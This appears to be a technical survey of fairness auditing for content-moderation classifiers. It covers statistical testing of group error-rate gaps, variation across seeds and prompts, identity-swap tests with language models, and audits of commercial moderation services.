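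Large groups have the opposite problem, because even trivial gaps become statistically significant. With 100,000 harmless posts per group, FPRs of 10.0% and 10.5% differ significantly, but few people would call the filter unfair for that alone. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, therefore test whether a gap exceeds a tolerated size chosen in advance. Statistics can't determine that size, so someone has to choose it. The paper offers one test for formally declaring a violation, which limits false accusations, and more sensitive tests for early warnings, which miss fewer real problems but raise more false alarms.

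### Many groups at once

An audit of every combination of race, sex and age can easily involve 50 groups. If the classifier treated them all alike, testing each at the 5% level would still produce two or three false alarms on average. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed methods for two aims in this situation.

The first aim is to certify that the classifier performs adequately for certain groups, which requires bounds that hold for all groups at the same time. The method resamples the test set many times, records the largest deviation across all groups in each resample, and sets the margin of error from those maximums. It rescales the deviations so that the noisiest small groups don't make the bounds too wide to be useful for the other groups.

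The second aim is to flag groups that the classifier treats badly. Cherian and Candès consider a false alarm less harmful than a false certificate, so they use a looser standard, the false discovery rate. At a rate of 10%, on average no more than about one in ten flagged groups should be a false alarm.

When applied to the COMPAS data to find groups with a false positive rate more than 5 percentage points above the average, the method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among Black defendants, the disparity it found came from the younger ones, a pattern that ProPublica's comparison of Black and white defendants could not show.

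Both guarantees are exact only for large samples. In simulations with 200 data points, bounds that should have held 90% of the time held 81% to 87% of the time. With 1,600 points, they held about 90% of the time. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) presents a successor method that is faster to compute because it avoids the repeated redrawing.

### Choosing which posts to query

Outside auditors often have to pay for every post they send to a company's classifier. Active auditing reduces the number of posts they need to send by choosing the most informative ones. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between two groups in AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful post a higher score than a random harmless one.

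The method starts with a small set of posts that covers both groups and both labels. It trains two small language models to match the classifier's scores on those posts, one while making the AUC gap between the groups as large as possible and the other while making it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between the gaps of these two models. The auditor then queries the classifier on the posts where the two models disagree most, retrains both models with the new scores, and repeats until the range is narrow enough.

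They first tested the method on a hate-speech classifier that they had deliberately biased, using a pool of about 50,000 news comments. The method needed an average of 144 queries to estimate the AUC gap to within 0.02, while random sampling balanced across groups and labels needed 5,956. The advantage was smaller when they asked GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, to guess people's occupations from short biographies. There the method needed 340 queries and random sampling needed 1,748. When an error of 0.05 was acceptable, the method needed 148 queries and random sampling needed 212.

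The range between the two models is not a guaranteed confidence interval. It contained the true gap more than 95% of the time for the news comments, but less often for the biographies, where the small models differed more from the one they were imitating. Training the models repeatedly also takes considerable computing power, which may offset some of a small organisation's savings.

More importantly for small groups, the method assumes that the auditor already knows the label and group of every post in the pool. It reduces the number of queries but not the amount of labelling, and it estimates the gap in the pool rather than on the platform. An auditor who queried all 790 TikTok clips would still have only 12 harmless clips in the unknown-language group.

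## Averaging over random seeds

If a developer retrains a classifier on the same data, the new model will usually classify some posts differently, and the gaps between groups will change. Researchers therefore often train a model several times and average the results. The average is a better measure of the training method than any single run, but it can hide large gaps in individual models.

### What a seed controls

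A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training. A developer who repeats a run with the same seed, software and hardware should get nearly the same model. The seed's effects depend on the setup. Developers build most text classifiers by fine-tuning a pretrained language model, which means training it further for one task. Most of the starting weights are therefore the same in every run. The seed sets the starting weights of the new final layers and the order in which the model sees the training texts. It often also controls dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

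In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested which of these elements matters most. They trained a small neural network to predict people's incomes from US survey data and compared its error rates for women and men. They varied both the starting weights and the order of the data in 50 runs, only the weights in another 50, and only the order in another 50. The gap in error rates between women and men varied about as much when only the order changed as when both did, and far less when only the weights changed. The examples used most recently in training strongly affected the gap, and predictions were least stable for under-represented groups.

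The gap also changed a lot from one pass through the data to the next within a single run. Ganesh and colleagues suggest measuring that variation instead of training dozens of models. This saves a lot of computing, but they trained their networks for 300 passes, and developers often fine-tune language models for only one to three.

In some studies the seed also determines which examples go into the test set. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) includes one such experiment with five seeds, and notes that the results mix training randomness with sampling variation. To measure the effect of training randomness alone, an auditor has to keep the test set fixed, as Ganesh and colleagues did.

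### How to average matrices

Suppose a developer trains a filter twice and tests both copies on the same 1,000 posts from one group, 200 of them harmful.

| | TP | FP | TPR | FPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 180 | 80 | 90% | 10% | 69.2% | 78.3% |
| Second run | 100 | 10 | 50% | 1.25% | 90.9% | 64.5% |
| Mean of the two runs' values | 140 | 45 | 70% | 5.6% | 80.1% | 71.4% |
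| Value computed from the mean matrix | 140 | 45 | 70% | 5.6% | 75.7% | 72.7% |

The auditor can average the counts and then divide by the row totals, or divide first and then average the rates. The result is the same for the TPR and FPR because every run has the same 200 harmful and 800 harmless posts.

Precision is different because its denominator, the number of flags, changes between runs. It was 260 in the first run and 110 in the second. The mean matrix gives more weight to the run with more flags, so its precision is 280 / 370, or 75.7%, while the plain mean of the two precisions is 80.1%. The two methods also give different values for F1 and macro-F1, for a similar reason. Either figure is acceptable if the author states which one it is. A reader who recomputes F1 from a published mean matrix and gets a slightly different number than the paper reports hasn't necessarily found a mistake.

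If the test set changes from run to run, even the error rates depend on whether we average the rates or add the counts. Suppose a small group has 50 harmless posts in one split, of which the filter flags 5, and 10 in another, of which it flags 3. The rates are 10% and 30%, with a mean of 20%. Adding the counts gives 8 / 60, or 13.3%. Adding the counts weights every post equally, while averaging the rates gives the 10 posts in the second split as much total weight as the 50 in the first. Adding the counts is usually better for small groups, and it still works if a split contains no harmless posts from the group. The splits may share posts, though, so the 60 may include duplicates.

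Developers can also combine the runs into a new classifier that flags a post when most of the runs flag it. The confusion matrix of this majority vote is not the average of the runs' matrices, because it depends on whether the runs make the same mistakes, as with a majority vote among annotators. Suppose each of three runs wrongly flags 10 of 100 harmless posts. The vote's FPR is zero if no two runs flag the same post, but if 15 posts each get a flag from exactly two runs, it is 15%, higher than the 10% of each run. An auditor who has only the averaged matrix can't tell these cases apart.

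### Gaps that cancel

Suppose a developer trains a filter five times and tests every copy on the same posts from groups M and N.

| Run | FPR, group M | FPR, group N | Gap (N − M), in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 14% | +6 |
| 2 | 14% | 9% | −5 |
| 3 | 9% | 13% | +4 |
| 4 | 15% | 9% | −6 |
| 5 | 10% | 11% | +1 |
| Mean | 11.2% | 11.2% | 0 |

The two groups have the same FPR in the averaged matrix. But their rates differ by at least 4 points in four of the five runs, and the mean absolute gap is 4.4 points.

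When all runs share a test set, the gap between two groups' rates in the averaged matrices cannot exceed the mean of the runs' absolute gaps. The two are equal only if no two runs have gaps of opposite sign. With more than two groups, the same bound applies to the highest rate minus the lowest. So averaging the matrices before computing the gap can only make a training method look fairer than its typical model.

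The mean absolute gap also has a drawback. Because absolute gaps can't be negative, their mean will be above zero even if training favours neither group and the runs scatter around zero. The 4.4 points show that a single model from this developer's method is likely to treat M and N unequally on this test set, but they aren't evidence that the method is biased against either group.

This matters because a platform normally deploys the model from one run, and its users are affected by that model alone. An averaged matrix is an audit of the training procedure, which is what a researcher needs to compare two procedures or publish a baseline for a dataset. If the platform deploys run 1, authors in N lose harmless posts almost twice as often as authors in M, even though run 4 would have been harder on M. If the platform retrains its filter every month, the disadvantage may move back and forth between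 the groups.

A developer could also train five models and deploy the one with the smallest gap. This is sensible, but the developer should then measure that model's gap again on new posts, because the smallest of five observed gaps is probably small partly by luck. A developer who wanted to mislead an auditor could change the gap more directly, since Ganesh and colleagues found that choosing the order of the data can raise or lower a model's fairness gap in a single extra training pass, with little effect on overall performance.

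Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, measured how much the gap can vary between seeds in toxicity classifiers. They fine-tuned 14 language models and compared the error rates for texts that mention a sensitive topic, such as religion, with those for texts that don't. On posts from Twitter and Gab, DeBERTa-large, the biggest of the 14, had a balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the true negative rate) of 0.79 to 0.80 across seeds, but its equalized odds gap for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. A developer comparing these runs only by accuracy would have had almost no reason to prefer the fairest one to the least fair. On a much larger dataset of comments on news articles, the gap varied by at most about 0.05.

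### Runs that flag different posts

Two runs can have identical matrices and still flag different people's posts.

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured how often such disagreement occurs. They fine-tuned a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the seed, and kept the 35 models whose error was close to that of a widely used public model. On 34% of the statements in four test datasets, at least one of the 35 models disagreed with the others. The researchers compare this to a court in which judges decide a third of the cases by flipping a coin. They argue that moderating content this way violates freedom of expression and procedural justice, because no rule explains why one person's post stays up and another's comes down.

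The comparison to coin flips overstates the randomness. If the models had flipped fair coins on 34% of the statements, two models picked at random would disagree on about 17% of all statements, but they disagreed on only 8.3%. On a typical disputed statement, about 30 of the 35 models agreed, so most authors would have got the same decision from most of the models. The 34% also depends on the number of models. A statement counts as disputed if even one model disagrees with the rest, so adding models can raise the figure but not lower it.

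The test datasets were also deliberately difficult. The public model was 83% accurate on one but only 58% to 68% on the other three. Ordinary posts are mostly easier, so the models would probably disagree about a smaller share of posts on a platform. However, the models sometimes disagreed even about statements on which all the human annotators had agreed, so the difficulty of the texts can't fully explain the disagreement.

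The models disagreed more about some target groups than others, giving conflicting verdicts on about 35% of statements against LGBTQ people and about 30% of misogynist or misandrist ones. The paper is inconsistent about these differences, since another passage gives 38% for statements about race and 20% for misogynist or misandrist ones. In a second set of 16 models, trained on different data, the share for racist speech was more than twice that for misogynist or misandrist speech. Gomez and colleagues consider any such difference discriminatory in itself, even if the error rates are equal. One can reject that conclusion and still accept that protection from abuse depends more on chance for some groups than for others, which an averaged matrix doesn't show.

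### Five runs are not five test sets

Training more models doesn't enlarge the test set. Suppose group N has 50 harmless posts, and by bad luck they include several that any version of the filter would flag. All five runs will then have a high FPR for N, and so will their average. As a rough rule,

variance of the mean rate = sampling variance + training variance / number of runs.

Averaging more runs reduces only the error from variation between runs, not the sampling error. With an FPR of 10% and 50 harmless posts, the sampling error has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. If the runs' rates vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 3 points, the mean of five runs has a standard error of √(4.2² + 3² / 5), or 4.4 points. An auditor who mistakenly treated the five runs as 250 separate posts would calculate a standard error of 1.9 points. Training 500 models instead of five would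 reduce the standard error only from 4.4 to 4.2 points.

A standard deviation estimated from a few runs is very uncertain. If the results follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about 0.6 to 2.9 times an estimate based on five runs. In the example of M and N, the gaps have a standard deviation of 5.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 3.2 to 15.3 points. With 20 runs, the interval would narrow to about 0.8 to 1.5 times the estimate.

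Published results often include only one of the two kinds of variation. An error bar may show the spread across seeds, which omits variation from sampling the test set, or a confidence interval for a single run, which omits variation between training runs. The two look the same in a chart, so the caption has to state which one is shown.

### A speech-recognition study with six seeds

The most careful comparison of the two comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) measured a system's word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong, for different groups of speakers. They adapted the system with 460 hours of recorded speech, using six seeds. Every run started from the same trained weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the recordings and the dropout.

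Black or African American speakers had the highest word error rate. Their rate varied by 4.68 percentage points across the six seeds, while the 95% sampling interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. A study that reported one run with its interval would have greatly understated the uncertainty. The true difference is probably larger, because the highest and lowest of six runs usually span less than the range in which 95% of runs would fall. If the runs follow a bell curve, that range would be about 7 points wide.

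A larger test set confirmed that sampling variation and variation across seeds are separate. When Ginjala and colleagues increased the number of recordings in a comparison of accents from 2,333 to 8,998, the sampling interval for the disparity became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

On new recordings of the same type as the training data, the overall word error rates of the six runs differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a more varied collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that did best on the familiar type of recording did worst. The usual check on a held-out part of the training data would not have shown which models were worse on other types of recording.

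To judge whether the seed effect was large, the researchers compared it with the effect of a deliberate design choice, how much the system compresses audio before processing it. In nine runs combining three seeds with three levels of compression, the seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the ethnicity gap and compression for 8%. For the gender and age gaps, compression accounted for about 90% of the variation. The seed produced more variation than compression in 23 of 30 combinations of demographic grouping and fairness measure.

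With 960 hours of training data, that number fell from 23 to 6. The extra recordings were also more varied, so the study can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The seed effect had grown between 100 and 460 hours, so more data did not always reduce it. Training for three passes instead of one didn't reduce it either.

Ginjala and colleagues used these results to set a seed budget. They used two measures. The first is the normalised gap, which is the highest group's word error rate minus the lowest, divided by the overall rate. The second is the ratio of the highest group's rate to the lowest.

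| Comparison at 460 hours | Standard deviation across seeds | Difference that two single runs must exceed | Seeds per system to detect a true difference of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, normalised gap | 0.108 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Ethnicity, ratio | 0.278 | 0.77 | 5 |
| Gender, ratio | 0.193 | 0.53 | 3 |
| Accent, ratio | 1.219 | 3.38 | 94 |

The third column is 2.77 times the standard deviation, because the results of both systems vary by chance. The last column assumes 80% power at the 5% significance level, and follows from the standard formula

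seeds per system = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)².

The same calculation works for a moderation filter. In the example of M and N, the gap has a standard deviation of 5.3 points across runs. If two developers each trained one model, their gaps would have to differ by almost 15 points before seed variation became an unlikely explanation. Each would have to train about 50 models to detect a true difference of 3 points between their training methods. The standard deviation comes from only five runs, so the number needed could be anywhere from about 18 to 410. Ginjala and colleagues also warn that their figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, and they interpret their result of 94 as more seeds than anyone will train.

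The study covers one family of English speech models, so its numbers shouldn't be applied to text classifiers. Even within the study, the ratio for ethnicity needed five seeds at 460 hours but only one at 960. An auditor therefore has to estimate the spread for the system being audited.

### When seeds barely matter

McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, report a case in which changing the seed made almost no difference. They used a Canadian college's records to build a model that predicts which students will complete their programmes, and tested six ways of adjusting its predictions to make them fairer. They repeated one of these adjustments with 20 seeds. The rates for every gender and residency group were identical in all 20 runs. Among the age groups, only the rates for students of unknown age changed, and their FPR varied by 0.5 percentage points.

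The contrast with the speech study is weaker than it looks, because McConvey and colleagues trained the main model once and repeated only the adjustment with different seeds. The adjustment relies on logistic regression, which has a single best solution, so different seeds should lead to nearly the same result, whereas a large neural network has many solutions that fit the training data about equally well. The 20 runs show that the adjustment was stable, but not whether retraining the main model would have changed the groups' rates.

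A result can be stable across seeds and still be unfair. In all 20 runs, the method's adjustment by residency changed 706 predictions, all for international students. The model already predicted success more often for international students than for domestic ones, and the adjustment widened that difference. It also raised from 56% to 77% the share of unsuccessful international students who were wrongly predicted to succeed, so fewer of those who needed help would have received it.

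### Prompted language models

Many newer moderation systems have no training run to repeat. The developer uses a written instruction, called a prompt, to ask a general-purpose language model whether a post breaks the rules. A seed can then affect only sampling, the random choice among possible next words. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is, and at zero the model takes the most likely word.

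Seeds have very little effect when the model always picks the most likely word. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested language models as moderators on seven safety datasets. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of the false positive and false negative rates was never more than 1.2 percentage points and was usually zero. The models answered "A" to flag a text and "B" to pass it. Hu also tried swapping the two letters and rewording the instruction, and these changes to the prompt had large effects.

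| Model and dataset | Rate | Original prompt | Letters swapped | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | FPR | 97% | 33% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Ethics | FPR | 100% | 42% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | FPR | 21% | 16% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Ethics | FNR | 47% | 25% | 51% |

The letters have nothing to do with whether a text is harmful, so a change from 97% to 33% is as arbitrary as one caused by changing the seed. The models are small and older, and Hu didn't split the results by demographic group.

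*Same Sentence, Different Construct* does split them, and its results show that a prompt can change the gap for one group. One model missed hate against immigrants more often than hate in otherwise identical sentences about other groups, and this excess rose from 2.9 to 6.7 percentage points when the researchers added a definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition listed national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and the model's explanations cited the omission. For hate against women, the same model's excess fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, which could be due to chance.

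Other results are more reassuring. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reports that two newer models kept the same decision on 95% and 96% of random posts as the policy in the prompt became more detailed. But most random posts are harmless, so if 5% of decisions change, that could still be large compared with the number of flagged posts. For models that classify images, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that disparities between groups were mostly similar under reworded prompts, with a few large exceptions.

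At higher temperatures, sampling also adds variation. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether chat models refuse harmful requests, which is a different task from moderation. As the temperature rose, the share of requests on which a model's decision changed between seeds increased from 5.1% to 23.6%. A second language model judged whether each answer was a refusal, so its mistakes may account for some of the changes.

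Even at temperature zero, the hardware and number format can change a decision. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the model, data and threshold fixed and varied only how computers did the arithmetic. One faster setting changed 41 of a language model's 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another, and many of the people affected differed between the two processors. None of these changes altered an audit's result under the tests Zhang and Chu had planned in advance.

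An eight-bit number format had a greater effect on a larger model. The model classed 54% of people as employed instead of 45%, and the gap between the sexes in that share fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, so the model passed a demographic parity test with a 5-point tolerance that it had failed before. But at the thresholds Zhang and Chu had fixed, the sampling interval already included the limit whenever such a change reversed a pass or fail, so an auditor who reported that interval would have known that the result was uncertain.

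*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) cites several papers that recommend testing a range of prompts and reporting the range of results. But a developer may have good reasons to prefer one prompt to another, whereas they have no reason to prefer one seed to another. Adding a definition changes the rule the model is supposed to apply, so averaging over prompts with different definitions would mix the results of different policies. Rewordings and letter swaps leave the rule unchanged, so they are the closest equivalent to seeds. An auditor can use them to check whether a gap depends on accidental features of the prompt, and should report the result for the deployed prompt separately.

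### What to report

Publishing every run's confusion matrix for each group is most useful. Five runs and three groups make 15 small tables, which fit easily in an appendix. Readers can then compute any average they want. If the author publishes only a mean matrix, as can happen with a dataset like COUNTER that has results for five seeds, readers can't recover the individual runs or the gaps between groups in each run.

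The author should also state what the seed controlled, whether every run used the same test set, and how many runs were left out. Baldini and colleagues, for example, dropped a few runs in which training had failed. If a platform already uses one of the models, the author should present that model's matrix first, since the other runs only indicate how the next version might differ.

For each gap, the report should give the mean, the lowest and highest values, and the sign in every run. For M and N, these would be a mean of 0, a range from −6 to +6, and a higher FPR for N in three of the five runs. The report should also give the sampling interval separately, next to these figures.

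A gap with the same sign in every run is better evidence of a consistent disadvantage than the mean gap, but five runs are still few. If each run were equally likely to favour either group, all five would favour the same one about 6% of the time, and six would do so about 3% of the time. Because the runs share a test set, an unusual sample of posts can also push every gap in the same direction. To rule that out, the auditor needs more posts from the smaller group.

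## What audits of harmful-content classifiers have found

Researchers have compared the error rates of harmful-content classifiers across groups since at least 2018, usually sorting texts by the people they mention or attack. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) found that their toxicity classifier gave high scores to harmless sentences merely because they contained an identity word such as "gay", and much of this work follows from that finding. To measure the problem, they put different identity words into the same short templates, producing 77,000 artificial test sentences, half of them toxic.

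They summarised the disparity by adding up each group's distance from the overall false positive rate:

total = sum over all groups of |overall FPR − group's FPR|.

For groups A and B in the opening example, the overall FPR is 6.25%, so the total is 3.75 + 3.75 = 7.5 percentage points. The total grows with the number of groups, so an audit of 50 groups will usually give a larger total than an audit of five, even if the typical disparity is the same. The total also describes only one threshold.

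Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) proposed measures that don't depend on a threshold. They are versions of AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that mention the same group. BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't. It is low when an identity word raises scores so much that harmless comments outrank toxic ones. BNSP AUC compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't. It is low when the classifier underrates abuse of the group.

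In 2021 Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short test cases covering 29 situations. Some cases are hateful, but a classifier might miss them because of a misspelling, for example. Others only look hateful, such as a quotation that the writer condemns. Most cases have matching versions for seven groups. The classifiers of that time made about twice as many mistakes on abuse of women as on abuse of the other groups.

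### Identical sentences about seven groups

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* repeats this test with newer models and stricter controls. The researchers selected 421 HateCheck templates (325 hateful and 96 harmless) that have the same wording for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. In September 2026 they asked four language models from Chinese developers to label each sentence and give a short reason. All four had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on the full suite.

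The study's main measure is the excess error. For each template, it takes a model's error on one group (1 for a mistake, 0 for a correct decision) and subtracts the average error on the other six:

excess error of a group = average over templates of (error on the group − mean error on the other six groups).

If a model misses a hateful template only when it names women, the template adds 1 to the total excess error for women and subtracts 1/6 from the total for each other group. The seven totals always add up to zero. If the model misses the template for all seven groups, none of the totals change, so difficult wording doesn't count against a particular group. But a model that missed every hateful sentence would also have no excess error, so an auditor needs the ordinary error rates as well.

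| Model | Extra misses for women, in points | 95% interval | Hateful templates where the decision depends on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 | 5.4 to 11.2 | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 | 2.3 to 6.6 | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 | 0.4 to 3.1 | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.5 | 0.9% |

Hy4 missed 32 hateful sentences about women, about 10% of the 325 templates, compared with an average of roughly 1.5% for the other groups. Many of the missed sentences were plain statements of contempt, such as "Women are just so sickening."

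The models' stated reasons suggest why they missed some hateful sentences about women. Given the sentence "I really can't stand women like you", Hy4 described it as personal dislike of one individual. When the same sentence named trans people, Hy4 described it as aversion to a group and labelled it hateful. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women but got right for at least one other group, and in 9 of 16 for DeepSeek. These counts rely on keyword patterns, and a model's stated reason may not be what caused its decision.

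Some of these decisions may be defensible when the threat is against one person. People often say "that woman" to refer to an individual, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the person's identity, so swapping the words may change the threat's meaning. This defence doesn't work for sentences about women in general.

Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt made Hy4 miss more hate against immigrants, and it did not eliminate the gap for women. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap was still 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek. The study goes too far in describing the gap as unchanged, because the interval for the change includes reductions of up to 3.7 points for Hy4 and 4.1 for DeepSeek. The definition may therefore have removed nearly half of Hy4's gap and most of DeepSeek's.

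### Why uncontrolled posts can give a different answer

Most of the gaps in false positive rate shrank towards zero when the wording was the same for every group. In the full suite, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 false positives for Black people were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On the 96 shared templates, GLM's excess false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 points, a difference of three or four sentences, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

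A confusion matrix built from ordinary posts mixes the effect of a group's name with the effect of what people write, as in the earlier birthday-greeting example. An identity-swap test keeps the rest of the wording constant, so it can show whether the name alone changes the decision, but not how often the group's members lose harmless posts. If a filter flags reclaimed slurs whoever they refer to, people who use those words still lose more posts than others do, and they can still object to this even if the swap test finds little excess error.

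Uncontrolled posts can also hide an effect of the name. Suppose a classifier catches every attack that contains a slur but misses 10% of other attacks on women and 2% of other attacks on men. If 80% of the attacks on women in the test set contain a slur, and none of the attacks on men do, the FNR is 2% for both. The matrices show no gap, although the classifier is five times as likely to miss an attack on women without a slur as an attack on men without one.

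Some apparent false positives result from how hate speech is defined. All four models wrongly labelled the same 26 cases. If their mistakes were independent within each kind of test, about three shared errors would be expected. In 24 of the 26 cases, the models labelled abuse of an individual or an unprotected group as hate speech. HateCheck counts this text as harmless because it doesn't attack a protected group. A platform that bans all personal abuse would count most of those decisions as correct.

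HateCheck's sentences are short, artificial and in English, so these gaps may differ in size on real posts. The test also has more hateful templates than harmless ones, which makes it better at detecting differences in missed hate speech than in wrongful flags.

### Five commercial moderation services

Many websites buy moderation from another company instead of training their own classifier. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five such services in 2024, without access to their models. The services may have changed since. Some of the same researchers later developed the active-auditing method, which reduces the number of queries an audit needs.

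The audit used four English datasets, two of which are especially different from each other. ToxiGen contains machine-written sentences, many of them hateful without any slur or insult, while HateXplain contains short social media posts with more explicit language.

| Service | FPR, ToxiGen | FNR, ToxiGen | FPR, HateXplain | FNR, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
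| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective API | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

Every service wrongly flagged more harmless texts in HateXplain than in ToxiGen, and missed more hateful texts in ToxiGen. Perspective's false positive rate was 1.2% on ToxiGen and 42.3% on HateXplain, so an error rate for Perspective means little without the name of the test set.

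One of the paper's figures for OpenAI must be wrong. Half of the ToxiGen texts are hateful, so a false positive rate of 5.6% and a false negative rate of 33.2% would give an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper reports 70.3%. If the accuracy and the false positive rate are right, OpenAI missed about 54% of the hateful texts.

Hartmann and colleagues compared target groups mainly by "pinned" AUC, which they calculated for each group on a mixture of half texts about that group and half a random sample of all texts. A value of 50% means the classifier ranks texts no better than chance. On ToxiGen, Google's service scored 76% for texts about women, 49% for Jewish people and 41% for disabled people. Microsoft's scored 71% for women and 49% for LGBTQIA+ people. Mixing in other texts makes the result hard to attribute to one group, and the researchers who introduced the measure later acknowledged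 its limitations.

The error rates the paper gives by group are easier to interpret. ToxiGen has 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. Only 200 were hateful, so at least 185 of the flagged texts were harmless. The FPR was therefore at least 92.5%, and a website that removed everything the service flagged would have deleted nearly all the harmless texts about Jewish people. The paper puts the highest group FPRs at up to 99%.

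The services generally flagged too many harmless texts about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. They more often missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people, and they also missed a lot of implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people.

### Which words caused the mistakes

Hartmann and colleagues then swapped identity words, comparing each marginalised group with a dominant one instead of comparing seven groups with each other. For example, they replaced "Muslim" with "Christian" and subtracted the original sentence's score from the altered sentence's score. A negative result means that the word for the marginalised group raised the score. They did this for nearly 26,000 pairs of artificial sentences and about 9,000 pairs based on HateXplain.

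The effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ people, and it varied a lot between words for the same group. The average difference was −0.24 for "gay" but only −0.05 for "LGBTQ+". Words for Asian and Latino people often scored lower than "white", which may help explain why the services missed attacks on those groups. OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall.

A difference in scores between groups doesn't always change a classifier's decision. In one example, "Being Muslim is fun" had an average score of 0.42 and the same sentence about Christians had 0.36. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would pass both sentences, and one with a threshold of 0.4 would flag only the first.

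Google's service did poorly at ranking texts about Muslims, yet in the swap test it gave "Muslim" and related words no large penalty. The researchers suggest that other words in the texts may have caused the errors. An auditor who looked only at the group's results might have asked Google to correct a reaction to the word "Muslim" that was not the main problem.

Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives, along with estimates of how much each word had contributed to the score. Neutral mentions of a group made up between 6% and 27% of each service's false positives, and posts that opposed hate made up another 6% to 9%. Implicit hate accounted for about a fifth to a quarter of the false negatives. The researchers attributed some of the apparent errors to wrong labels in the datasets, since they considered 2% to 13% of the false positives hateful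 and 7% to 12% of the false negatives harmless.

### When the classifier is confidently wrong

Platforms often remove only posts with very high scores and send uncertain ones to human reviewers. This protects a group only if the classifier is uncertain when it misclassifies that group's posts. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) tested this with the small language model DistilBERT and 20,000 comments from news sites. The groups are identities that the comments mention, and a comment that mentions several counts only towards the first.

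With ordinary training, the model had an overall error rate of 5.35%. When it classified only the 70% of comments on which it was most confident, the error rate fell to 0.75%, but the benefits were unequal across groups. The error rate on comments that mentioned white people was 19.9 percentage points higher than on comments that mentioned no identity, and setting aside the uncertain comments only reduced this gap to 11.4 points. For comments that mentioned women, the gap fell from 3.6 points to almost zero.

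Reviewers would never see many of the model's mistakes on comments about white people. One harmless comment stated that police shoot white people about half as often as Black people, and the model gave it a toxicity score of 0.68. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* found a related problem with a language model's stated confidence. MiniMax's stated confidence was at least 0.9 on 84% of its mistakes, so sending reviewers only its less confident decisions would leave most errors uncorrected.

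Surana also measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average difference between predicted and actual results across bins of comments with similar scores, weighted by the number of comments in each bin. A perfectly calibrated model has a true ECE of zero. The overall ECE was 0.013, but it was 0.087 for comments mentioning white people, 0.095 for Black people and 0.144 for Jewish people.

Sampling error probably accounts for much of the difference. ECE ignores the direction of each deviation, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling. Only 83 comments counted towards the Jewish group, against 18,217 that mentioned no identity. Spread over 15 bins, 83 comments could easily give an ECE of 0.05 to 0.1 even if the scores were perfectly calibrated. Surana's calibration gap for comments about Black people is also near the bottom of its bootstrap interval (0.085, in an interval of 0.077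 to 0.180), as one would expect if resampling had added more noise. The miscalibration may well be real, but these figures overstate it.

Surana then tried two training methods meant to help small groups. Reweighting gave rare groups more weight, and Group DRO concentrated on whichever group the model currently handled worst. Both improved BPSN AUC for all eight identities. For white people, it rose from 0.78 to 0.88 with reweighting and to 0.87 with Group DRO.

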